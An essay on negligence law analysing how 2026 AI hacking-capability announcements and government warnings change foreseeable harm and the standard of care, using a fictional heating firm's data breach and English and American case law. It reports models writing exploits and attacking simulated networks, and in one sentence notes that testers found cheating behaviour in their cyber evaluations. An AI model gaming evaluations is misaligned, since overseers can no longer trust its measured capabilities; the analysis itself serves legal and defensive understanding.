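# How frontier AI capability announcements change what counts as foreseeable harm in negligence

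## The 2026 announcements and the questions negligence law asks

Negligence is the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. How much care is reasonable depends partly on what a careful person would have foreseen, so new information about a danger can affect a claim even when the law stays the same. In 2026, AI developers and government testers published a series of capability announcements, which are public statements that an AI model can do something dangerous. These concerned computer hacking, which threatens almost any organisation that keeps records on a networked computer. Whether the announcements raise the care that courts require of those organisations depends first on what the developers and testers claimed and how well they supported it.

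### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time). Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker and not yet fixed, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

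Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both, as the research group Epoch AI points out in a review of the evidence on Mythos. The bigger jump was in exploitation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, describes a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would have to get past, so it measures skill at one stage of an attack. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

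Another of their findings probably matters more to ordinary organisations. The model built a working attack without human help, given only the public reference number of a flaw that the maker had already fixed and the record of the code change. That job had taken skilled researchers days to weeks. Most organisations take some time to install a published fix, and Carlini and colleagues advised them to shorten this patch window.

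Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its files so that it could later prove it had held them, and it conceded that the secrecy made some claims hard to verify. Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A defendant's lawyer would certainly point out that the contractors were working for a company that sells the model.

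Anthropic decided against general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) gives the model's ability to join small exploits into complete attacks as a main reason for this caution. Instead, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted to get important software fixed before other developers' models caught up, which it expected to happen soon. Companies without access learned of the danger on 7 April but could not use the model.

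### The UK government's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI first gave the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

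AISI then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site.

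These networks were easier to attack than real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack began with the intruder already inside. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", and said it could not tell whether the model would beat good defences. This narrow conclusion may be more useful in a negligence claim than Anthropic's sweeping one, because AISI has nothing to sell and the conclusion describes the sort of company that a victim of data theft might well sue. AISI's advice to organisations was conventional: install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs.

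AISI tested again within weeks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend too. AISI acknowledged that the newest figures rest on only six long tasks, and in July it added that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations. Anyone relying on a success rate in court can expect a request for the transcripts behind it.

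### How the capability spread

Restricted access to Mythos Preview kept this level of skill from the general public for about three weeks. On 30 April the programmer Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Like AISI, the technology news site The Decoder said that nobody knew how either model would perform against a well-defended system, but that both were clearly capable of attacking a poorly protected network.

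Developers add safeguards to the public versions of their models, so general sale does not give every customer the full capability. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as its restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky hacking requests to a weaker model, while a small group of vetted defenders gets Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already published flaw in Windows.

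Open-weight models are harder to contain because their developers publish the model's parameters (its weights), so anyone with the hardware can run a copy, alter it and remove its safeguards. In mid-June the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that independent tests put it in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. Official testers soon qualified that comparison. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it, which places it short of Mythos Preview. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model scored 21.4% on a test of building exploits for the software inside the Chrome browser, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Sivesind's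 report and CAISI's result are compatible if GLM-5.2 was good at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them. But it refused none of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI set.

In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights. It finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, and CAISI (2026) noted that four publicly released closed models had already done so. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company conceded that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. Observers disagree about how good GLM-5.3 is. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 30 September that Anthropic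 considered it comparable to Mythos. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open-weight models but level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those closed models predate Mythos Preview.

By December 2026, any paying customer could use Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor to Fable 5, and anyone with suitable hardware could run a strong open-weight model that no developer could switch off. Some of the harm had already occurred. Axios reported in August that researchers had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a flood of critical flaw disclosures in October as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Official warnings had come earlier, including one in June from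 the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, Britain and Australia (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

### What a claimant has to prove

Calder Heating, a fictional company with 180 staff, services boilers across three counties and holds records on 60,000 customers: names, addresses, bank details and, for some households, a note that someone there is elderly or ill and needs priority in a breakdown. In November 2026 an intruder gets in through Calder's remote-access software. The software's maker had published a fix 19 days earlier, but Calder installs updates once a month. The intruder copies the customer records and shuts down the booking system for four days.

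The customers suffer different harms. One pays a fake £4,000 bill to a thief who quotes her real account details. Thousands lose sleep but suffer no other harm. An elderly man's boiler fails during the shutdown, and after three nights without heat he is in hospital.

To win in negligence, in England or in an American state, each of them has to prove four things.

- Duty: the law required Calder to take care to protect people like this customer from this sort of harm. Judges decide this as a question of law.
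- Breach of duty: Calder fell below the standard of care, which is usually the conduct of a reasonable person in the same position. (A data breach, the theft itself, is a different thing. A company can suffer one without any breach of duty.) The argument here would be about the 19 days.
- Causation: the customer would have escaped the loss if Calder had taken proper care. If the intruder would have got in anyway through some other flaw, the late update made no difference.
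- Compensable damage: the customer suffered a kind of loss for which negligence law gives money.

A claimant who fails on any one of them loses. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007) the House of Lords, then the highest court for England, refused compensation to workers whose exposure to asbestos had left them with harmless scarring and a fear of future disease, holding that anxiety about a future risk was not damage. The sleepless customers, who merely fear fraud, are in much the same position in English negligence law, however badly Calder behaved and whatever AI companies had published, though data-protection statutes may give them a separate claim. The £4,000 loss is purely financial, and courts in both countries are more reluctant to compensate that kind of loss than bodily injury. The man in hospital has suffered the most familiar kind of damage, but he may have the hardest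 argument on everything else.

### Three jobs for foreseeability

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it at the time. Foreseeability comes up at three points in a negligence claim, and an announcement like Anthropic's can matter a great deal at one of them but very little at the others.

English judges apply foreseeability very generally when deciding whether a duty exists. In new situations, they follow *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) and consider whether harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The Supreme Court added in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) that judges should start from established categories of duty and extend them cautiously. At that level of generality, carelessness with Calder's customer records could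 obviously harm customers, and everyone knew this long before April 2026. Calder's better arguments against a duty are that a criminal did the damage and that most of the losses are financial, and new evidence about AI does little to answer either.

American law is less uniform. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court held that a railway owed no duty to a passenger whom its staff could not have expected to endanger. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary by the American Law Institute, advises judges to leave foreseeability out of the duty question and let the jury consider it under breach. In some states, though, a duty to guard against crime depends partly on how foreseeable the crime was. A capability announcement could help a claimant establish a duty in those states.

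The announcements matter most to breach, because the court must consider how likely an attack was, how quickly it would come, how much harm it would do, and what it would have cost to prevent. New South Wales sets out the test in section 5B of its Civil Liability Act 2002, under which a person is negligent in failing to take precautions only if the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and a reasonable person would have taken them. Calder could hardly deny that it foresaw hacking. The customers would argue that a monthly update cycle looks much less reasonable once a machine can turn a published fix into an attack without skilled help.

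Calder can reply that Anthropic's announcement was mostly about software makers and that only a small circle could use Mythos Preview in April. By November, however, Calder could no longer say that such tools were out of criminals' reach. AISI's simulated attack began inside the network, so it is poor evidence of how easily an intruder gets in. It is better evidence of what an intruder can do once inside, which bears on whether Calder should have separated its booking system from its customer database or kept logs that would have exposed the intruder. A claimant who complains about the network's layout can therefore use AISI's "Last Ones" results, but one who complains about the 19 days needs the findings on published flaws from Carlini and colleagues.

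Foreseeability comes up again when the court decides which losses the defendant must pay for, a question that English lawyers call remoteness and Americans usually call proximate cause or scope of liability. The leading case is *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961). A ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire destroyed a wharf. The Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that the defendant did not have to pay for the fire because, on the evidence, a reasonable person would not have known that the oil could burn on water. The kind of damage must be foreseeable, but the House of Lords held in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) that the way it comes about need not be. In that case, a paraffin lamp left at an open manhole exploded and burned a boy. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was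 not.

Under *Hughes*, the announcements are almost irrelevant to the claim of the customer who lost £4,000. Fraud is the natural result of stolen bank details, and it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. The claim of the man in hospital is less clear-cut. Calder might argue that it expected a hacker to steal a file, not to paralyse the company. AISI's results weaken that argument, since the simulated attack ended in control of an entire corporate network. But Calder's own list of vulnerable households is probably stronger evidence than any AI publication, because it proves that the company knew what a winter breakdown could do to them.

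### The test and what satisfies it

Courts can now expect more of companies like Calder without any change in the law. The standard of care in England still goes back to *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), in which the court defined negligence by what a reasonable person would or would not do. One of the most severe frosts on record had dislodged a plug in the waterworks' pipes, and water flooded Blyth's house. The company won because it had guarded against the frosts that experience had taught careful people to expect. If equally severe frosts had come every winter after that, the same test would eventually have required sturdier fittings.

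Only an appeal court or a legislature can change the negligence test, but Anthropic and AISI can supply evidence about how severe the risks have become.

If an English judge had decided in 2022 that a monthly update cycle was reasonable for a firm of Calder's size, that decision would not bind a judge hearing a claim about November 2026. The House of Lords held in *Qualcast (Wolverhampton) v Haynes* (1959) that a finding about what reasonable care required on particular facts is not a precedent for later cases. The US Supreme Court held in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v Goodman* (1927) that a driver at a railway crossing who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v Wabash Railway*, it similarly warned against turning such judgments into fixed rules of law.

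When an appeal court changes a common-law test, the new version normally applies to past events too, but when only the evidence has changed, a court still judges each company by what it should have known when it acted. If the intruder had attacked Calder in March 2026, the later Mythos announcement would not help its customers prove breach. For an attack in November, the argument is about whether Calder, a heating company with 180 staff and very possibly no security specialist, should have learned of the danger by then, and from whom.

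## When a published warning becomes something an organisation should know

Calder's customers can win this argument even if nobody at Calder had read anything about AI. A court treats a defendant as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Without such a rule, a company could reduce its legal risk by not reading warnings. Section 5B of the New South Wales Act includes constructive knowledge in its definition of a foreseeable risk, which is one "of which the person knew or ought to have known".

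When a danger is new, the court also has to choose a date of knowledge, from which it treats a class of defendants as knowing of the risk. (In the English law on time limits, the same phrase means the day on which a claimant learned enough to sue.) Most of the English law on when defendants should have known of a risk comes from industrial disease cases, because oil, noise and asbestos injured people over decades while the science changed. These cases are a good guide to how judges decide when information has reached the people who needed it, but not to whether Calder owed a duty or which losses it must pay for, because they concerned workers' bodies rather than customers' data.

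### A danger nobody had published

On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. Their anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had taken the anaesthetic from glass ampoules the hospital kept in phenol to disinfect the outside. Phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Graham knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous, and he had checked each ampoule for cracks. He did not know that an ampoule could have cracks that ordinary inspection would miss.

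The men lost in the Court of Appeal in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). A textbook first drew British anaesthetists' attention to invisible cracks in glass ampoules in 1951, four years after Dr Graham anaesthetised the men, and Lord Justice Denning refused to "look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook came out could not complain if a court found it negligent.

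Knowledge of a hazard has to be circulating among people in the defendant's position before the defendant is expected to have it. In 1947 some hospitals already dyed their phenol a deep colour, which would have revealed the leak, and American publications had mentioned colouring. But Graham had never heard of deep dyeing as a precaution, and Lord Justice Somervell would not infer negligence merely because other hospitals did it. By that reasoning, a heating company in 2025 would not have been expected to know of an academic paper about machine-written exploits, however good the paper was.

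### Keeping reasonably abreast

Once information is in circulation, a defendant has to keep up with it. The leading statement of this duty comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), usually known as *Stokes v GKN*. A factory worker died of cancer of the scrotum after mineral oil had soaked his clothes for years. The company knew of the risk but neither told its workers about it nor arranged regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held the company negligent, and English judges still apply his account of what a reasonable and prudent employer does.

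Under that account, an employer may follow a long-standing general practice that has run without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer who knows more than average may have to do more than average. The employer then uses what it knows or ought to know to weigh the likelihood and gravity of the injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions.

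*Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) is the best-known example of a judge choosing the date from which employers should have acted. Shipyards in north-east England had never protected their men against noise, though everyone in the trade had always known that loud noise caused deafness. Mr Justice Mustill rejected any date around the Second World War, and he thought 1973 too late. An effective earplug reached the British market in 1951, but so inconspicuously that he thought it too harsh to expect employers to act on it. He settled on 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published *Noise and the Worker*, a pamphlet for employers, after which he saw "no excuse for ignorance". He also relied on the fact that reasonably good ear protection was by then easy to get, so the warning alone might not have been enough.

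The choice of 1963 made a large difference to the men's compensation. According to legalguide.ie, some had worked in the yards since the 1930s and had lost much of their hearing before 1963, and each man was compensated only for the further loss after that date.

Mustill said employers had to keep up to date, but that a court should be "slow to blame" an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". The 1963 date did not apply to every employer. Walton, a solicitor in Middlesbrough, reported a later deafness claim in which the judge heard expert evidence and set that defendant's date at 1972.

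How long information takes to reach ordinary employers depends on where it appears. In the Court of Appeal's *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024), Lord Justice Stuart-Smith traced how this happened with asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer that very light exposure can cause. A 1960 paper reported 33 cases from South Africa, some in people who had never worked in a mine. For the next five years, hardly anyone outside the medical journals discussed the danger of light exposure. A 1965 study of 83 London patients included people who had only shared a house with an asbestos worker or lived near a factory, and the *Sunday Times* ran a major article on it that October. The parties accepted that reasonably well-informed employers should have quickly understood the risk after that. The two men whose families were suing had worked with asbestos in or before 1960, and both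 claims failed.

Stuart-Smith endorsed the approach Lord Justice Underhill had used in *Bussey v Anglia Heating* (2018). The court first considers how quickly the published knowledge spread among reasonable and prudent employers whose staff worked with the material, and only then whether this employer took proper precautions. The asbestos information took five years to get from a specialist journal to a Sunday newspaper, while the equivalent step in 2026, from Anthropic's technical account to a letter from government ministers, took eight days.

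### Two dates in one industry

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) is probably the closest precedent to the problems of 2026, because the danger was publicly known, official advice existed, and some companies had studied the danger much more closely than others.

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years the noise around her averaged about 85 decibels over the working day, and it damaged her hearing slightly. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice with a limit of 90 decibels. The code expressly warned that the limit would not remove all risk, and by 1976 an employer who did the research could have estimated the remaining risk. The court had to decide when employers should have stopped relying on the limit.

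The trial judge set different dates for average employers and for two large companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. He held that an average employer could rely on the code until the terms of a stricter European directive became generally known, through a government consultation paper issued in 1987 and open for comment until mid-1988. He allowed about two years to organise ear protection, so liability began on 1 January 1990, the day new regulations took effect. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had understood the risk below 90 decibels by the beginning of 1983, so with the same two years' grace they were potentially liable from 1985. Mrs Baker's employer counted as average, so she did not get the £5,000 that the judge would otherwise have awarded her.

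The two companies' own papers counted heavily against them. In 1983 Courtaulds set up a noise committee, and its legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. A Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 set out what percentage of workers could expect hearing damage at 85 decibels after five years, ten years and at intervals up to forty years. Mrs Baker's employer had an insurer's survey that suggested ear protection above 87 decibels, and one of its managers knew of the European proposals, but the judge thought this was not enough to set it apart from the great majority of employers. The smallest company, Guy Warwick, which had fewer than 400 employees, was also given the 1990 date, although there was no evidence that anyone there had even heard of the code.

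The Court of Appeal moved the dates earlier, and the Supreme Court restored the judge's dates by three votes to two. The justices disagreed about why knowing more should matter. Lord Mance thought that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had no facts that others lacked and had only taken the published facts more seriously. He objected to penalising a company that had acted alone for not doing more. He would have kept the earlier date for companies whose resources or diligence had produced fresh knowledge. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that a company had concluded that the official limit was no longer acceptable, so Lord Mance had no majority on the point. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenters, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, would have held all of these employers liable from the late 1970s, because the material was available by 1976.

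The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive to treat a company with a safety department more harshly than one that had paid no attention. The rule gives companies some reason not to investigate, but the incentive is weaker than it looks, because a company that avoids learning about a risk is still held to the date by which an average employer should have known of it.

### Superior knowledge and manufacturers in American law

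American courts also start from what a reasonable person would know and then add anything else the defendant knew. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the jury takes a defendant's above-average skill or knowledge into account when judging the defendant's conduct. In *Cervelli v Graves* (1983), a professional driver with ten years' experience had been in a collision on an icy road, and the trial judge's instructions to the jury left exceptional skill out of account. Wyoming's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. An American jury would hear about something like Courtaulds' noise committee and decide how much weight to give it.

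Manufacturers face a stricter rule. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos from 1936 to 1969 and contracted asbestosis and mesothelioma. In *Borel v Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeal court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the makers for failing to warn him. Researchers published the first large study of insulation workers only in the mid-1960s, but the court held that the jury could find the danger foreseeable earlier because a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge and skill in its own product. It must keep up with scientific discoveries and test what it sells. The evidence suggested that none of the makers had ever tested how their insulation affected the men who installed it.

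*Borel* rested mainly on strict product liability, which does not depend on carelessness. But the jury also found most of the manufacturers negligent, and the court limited the duty to warn to dangers that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The court's account of what an expert ought to know therefore carries over to negligence. As a result, a manufacturer can be expected to know of a danger years before the firms that buy its product.

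### What governments told businesses in 2026

Two official warnings have a strong claim to play the part in 2026 that *Noise and the Worker* played in 1963.

British ministers issued the earlier one on 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, explained that AI models could now do hacking work that used to need rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They named Mythos and cited AISI's finding that it was substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model AISI had assessed before. They wrote that criminals would target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector".

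They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, if they had not done so recently, and regularly after that. They asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security, to follow the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and to join its free Early Warning service. The letter sets no deadline for installing updates, but the Cyber Essentials rules require certified firms to install updates for serious flaws within 14 days of their release, and Calder took 19 days.

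On 22 June the Five Eyes (2026) cybersecurity agencies followed with a joint statement signed by six agency heads from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. They addressed leaders, boards and executives, and also called on software vendors to act. They expected AI to transform hacking within months rather than years. They listed five actions: connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with software that its maker no longer supports, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for an incident. They wanted faster fixes because AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which is the point that matters to Calder.

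Neither document has legal force, but the 1963 pamphlet had none either. Such a document affects the date from which an organisation should know of a risk because it comes from a body that ordinary businesses have reason to trust and is written for readers without specialist training. Others then pass it on. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's client note *Five Eyes on AIs* (14 July 2026) reproduced all five actions and pointed out that the agencies had not named any particular model.

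Kendall and Jarvis recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, and the agencies described their own list as "not new". A company might therefore argue that the standard of care had not changed either. The argument is partly right, but it can hurt the company that makes it. If prompt updating was already the advice, a firm that updated slowly was arguably in breach before Mythos was announced, and its customers would need a date in 2026 only to show that a delay tolerable in 2025 had become too long. The Five Eyes agencies were explicit on that point, calling the old actions "now urgent" and telling leaders to reassess long-standing trade-offs.

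### A bank, a software company and a heating firm

If the courts apply these cases to 2026 in the ordinary way, they will find that a large bank or a software company should have known of the warning within days of 7 April, and a firm like Calder's at some point between midsummer and early autumn.

A large bank employs people to follow this sort of news, and it would struggle to persuade a judge that they missed it. The ministers had also promised that regulators would send advice to the sectors they supervise. It is harder to decide whether a particular bank knew even more than other banks. JPMorganChase, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from the start. A bank that runs such a model on its own systems learns facts that no outsider has, so its date of knowledge would be early even on Lord Mance's narrow view. A bank whose risk committee merely read Anthropic's announcement and recorded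 its alarm in the minutes is closer to Courtaulds in 1983. Lord Dyson would hold it to what it had concluded but Lord Mance would not, so the point remains arguable in an English court.

The date is set differently for a software company. The April announcement was mostly about software flaws, which are its own field, and under *Borel* an American court would expect it to keep up with technical publications that a heating engineer will never see. The company's size makes little difference, since a firm of thirty people that sells remote-access software is as much the expert on that product as Microsoft is on Windows. The company could fairly object that on 7 April the only evidence came from a business with a model to sell. But AISI had tested the model by the time of the ministers' letter, so the objection delays the date by about a week. Once somebody reports a specific flaw in its product,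 the company has actual knowledge of that flaw, and constructive knowledge of it no longer matters.

Calder's date is the most open to dispute. Its lawyers would stress that the ministers published their letter on a government website, that nobody can show it reached a heating firm with 180 staff, and that a busy manager could reasonably have thought the story was about big technology companies. In *Baker*, the judge held an average employer to the new limit only from when it became generally known, not from the day officials in Brussels or London first wrote it down.

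The customers have the stronger argument, at least for an attack in November. *Noise and the Worker* went to employers generally, as the ministers' letter did, and Mustill did not require proof that each shipyard had read it. The ministers had specifically said that small companies were targets. By November the letter was seven months old and the Five Eyes statement nearly five, and law firms had been sending the advice to their clients. Anyone who maintained Calder's computers would have seen some of that advice. The argument would be weaker for an attack in early May, because three weeks is not long for news to travel from a government website to a heating company. The customers would then do better to argue that monthly updating was already too slow by older standards.

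A company is not in breach as soon as it knows of a risk, because it needs time to act. The knitting companies got two years to measure noise, buy equipment and train staff, in line with what judges had allowed in other cases. Lord Mance would have given Courtaulds only nine months, because it had already carried out its surveys. The time allowed should therefore depend on the precaution and on how much the company has already done. Calder could switch from monthly to weekly updates in a few weeks, so that change was overdue by November. Replacing an old booking system that its maker no longer supports could take a year or more, so the same warnings would not yet put Calder in breach for failing to replace it.

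### A warning without a named weakness

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a warning that was much harder to act on. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public, and they did not identify the algorithms or reveal their methods. They thought the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

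Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The article also reported that the British agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, but that it too saw no immediate threat.

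Anyone who read in April that a model could turn a published fix into an attack could see, without knowing anything more, that installing fixes sooner would help. In December, by contrast, a reader could not tell whether the weakness affected any system he owned. Calder encrypts its customer records with whatever its suppliers built in, so on 6 December it could do nothing useful except ask them about their plans and install what they sent. It would be very hard to say that the joint statement gave Calder knowledge of a risk in any particular product.

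The official reassurance helps defendants too. The knitting companies won in *Baker* largely because they had relied on clear official guidance that a certain level of noise was acceptable. A company that kept using its existing encryption through December could likewise point to reassurance from two governments' cybersecurity agencies and the discoverers themselves. Lord Dyson noted that official guidance stops being a defence once it falls behind the science, so the protection would last only until someone published further research. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the weaknesses than anybody, gave themselves until mid-2027 to make the change, which perhaps unintentionally offers everyone else a measure of how long it should take.

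Some organisations cannot wait that long. The NSA gave no public reason for its instruction on 2 December, but the operators it addressed knew what it wanted them to do and had good reason to trust its judgment. A reasonable operator would follow such an instruction without seeing the mathematics, so these operators should have known of the risk from that date. For a British retailer, the instruction is weak evidence because it was not addressed to retailers. A bank is somewhere in between. Some of its records will still be sensitive in ten years, and a thief can copy them now and decrypt them later, so it had a reason to change its encryption before either announcement. After them, it would find it difficult to justify having no plan. Anthropic and OpenAI are the most exposed because they have had actual knowledge since the day of their discoveries, and a court could expect precautions from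 them that it would expect from nobody else.

### Vague, disputed and frequent warnings

A vague warning can still require an organisation to act. In *Jeromson v Shell Tankers* (2001), which Stuart-Smith discussed in *White*, ships' engineers had worked with asbestos lagging in the 1950s. Employers then knew that the dust was dangerous, but nobody could state a safe amount. Shell argued that the danger of light exposure became known only in the 1960s. It lost because a prudent employer would have taken precautions or at least made inquiries, and the Factory Inspectorate would have responded to those inquiries by advising it to provide respirators.

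Claimants have since argued that *Jeromson* requires employers to guard against anything science has not ruled out, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *White*. In *Jeromson*, Shell's engineers had breathed dust at levels already recognised as harmful. An employer need not guard against a risk that nobody has yet identified. The trial judge in *White* observed that it would be odd to blame an employer for not seeking advice if the advice would have been not to worry.

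Together, the two decisions suggest a workable test for a vague warning, based on what a sensible person would have learned by asking about it. Calder can fairly be held responsible for not asking about the April letter, because a manager who phoned an IT contractor would have been told to install updates faster. The same call about encryption in December would probably have led to advice to wait for the suppliers.

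Objections to a warning count for more when they dispute the danger than when they dispute the cost. In 1982 the European Commission published a draft directive with a noise limit of 85 decibels, but withdrew it in 1984 after industry objected. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith thought the draft should have put every employer on notice. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, and Lord Mance pointed out that a Commission draft is only a proposal for legislation. But Courtaulds had campaigned against the draft because protection would be expensive, and had never claimed that the noise was harmless. The trial judge treated its part in that debate as evidence that it knew of the harm. If a company lobbied in 2026 against shorter deadlines for installing fixes because of the cost, a claimant may use its submission as similar evidence.

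In April there was real disagreement about the danger, but AISI's tests resolved much of it within weeks. Some details can still be disputed. For instance, the ministers wrote that the models' abilities were doubling every four months, a little faster than AISI had estimated in February, but an organisation does not need the exact figure to decide how often to install updates.

Frequency is the hardest of the three to assess, and none of these cases was decided on it. By the end of 2026 a British company had heard from ministers, an alliance of agencies, security vendors, and perhaps its regulator, insurer and solicitors, nearly all urging it to act at once. A small firm cannot treat every message as an emergency. It can reasonably deal with the worst risks first, as British noise policy did in the 1970s, when an official committee defended the 90-decibel limit partly by arguing that limited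 resources should go to the workers in most danger. But repetition also makes ignorance less believable. Where several official bodies independently give the same advice, as they did on installing fixes quickly, a court is likely to find that a busy reader should have noticed it. A firm can answer the charge that it ignored the other advice if it has a dated note of what it followed first and why. If it simply filed the warnings and changed nothing, its customers have the same kind of evidence that Pretty Polly's 1982 memorandum provided.

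## Which precautions become reasonable when attacks get likelier and faster

Even if a court accepts that by November 2026 Calder should have known how quickly a model can turn a published fix into an attack, Calder's customers must still name a precaution it failed to take and persuade the court that a reasonable company would have taken it. They might argue that Calder should have installed the update within days, kept its booking system separate from its customer records, or bought one of the AI products that now help defenders. All of these cost money, and negligence law does not require every precaution that would make somebody safer.

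### Weighing the risk against the cost

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords rejected Bessie Stone's claim against a cricket club after a ball hit her outside her house. The ball had travelled nearly 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. The club's members knew that a ball could reach the road, but Lord Porter counted only six proved occasions in 38 years when one had. Lord Oaksey thought that life would be almost impossible if people had to guard against every risk they could foresee, and that a careful person guards against those that are reasonably likely to happen.

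Lord Reid agreed, but added a qualification that matters more now than the result. He said that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. On his view, cost can excuse running a small risk but not a substantial one.

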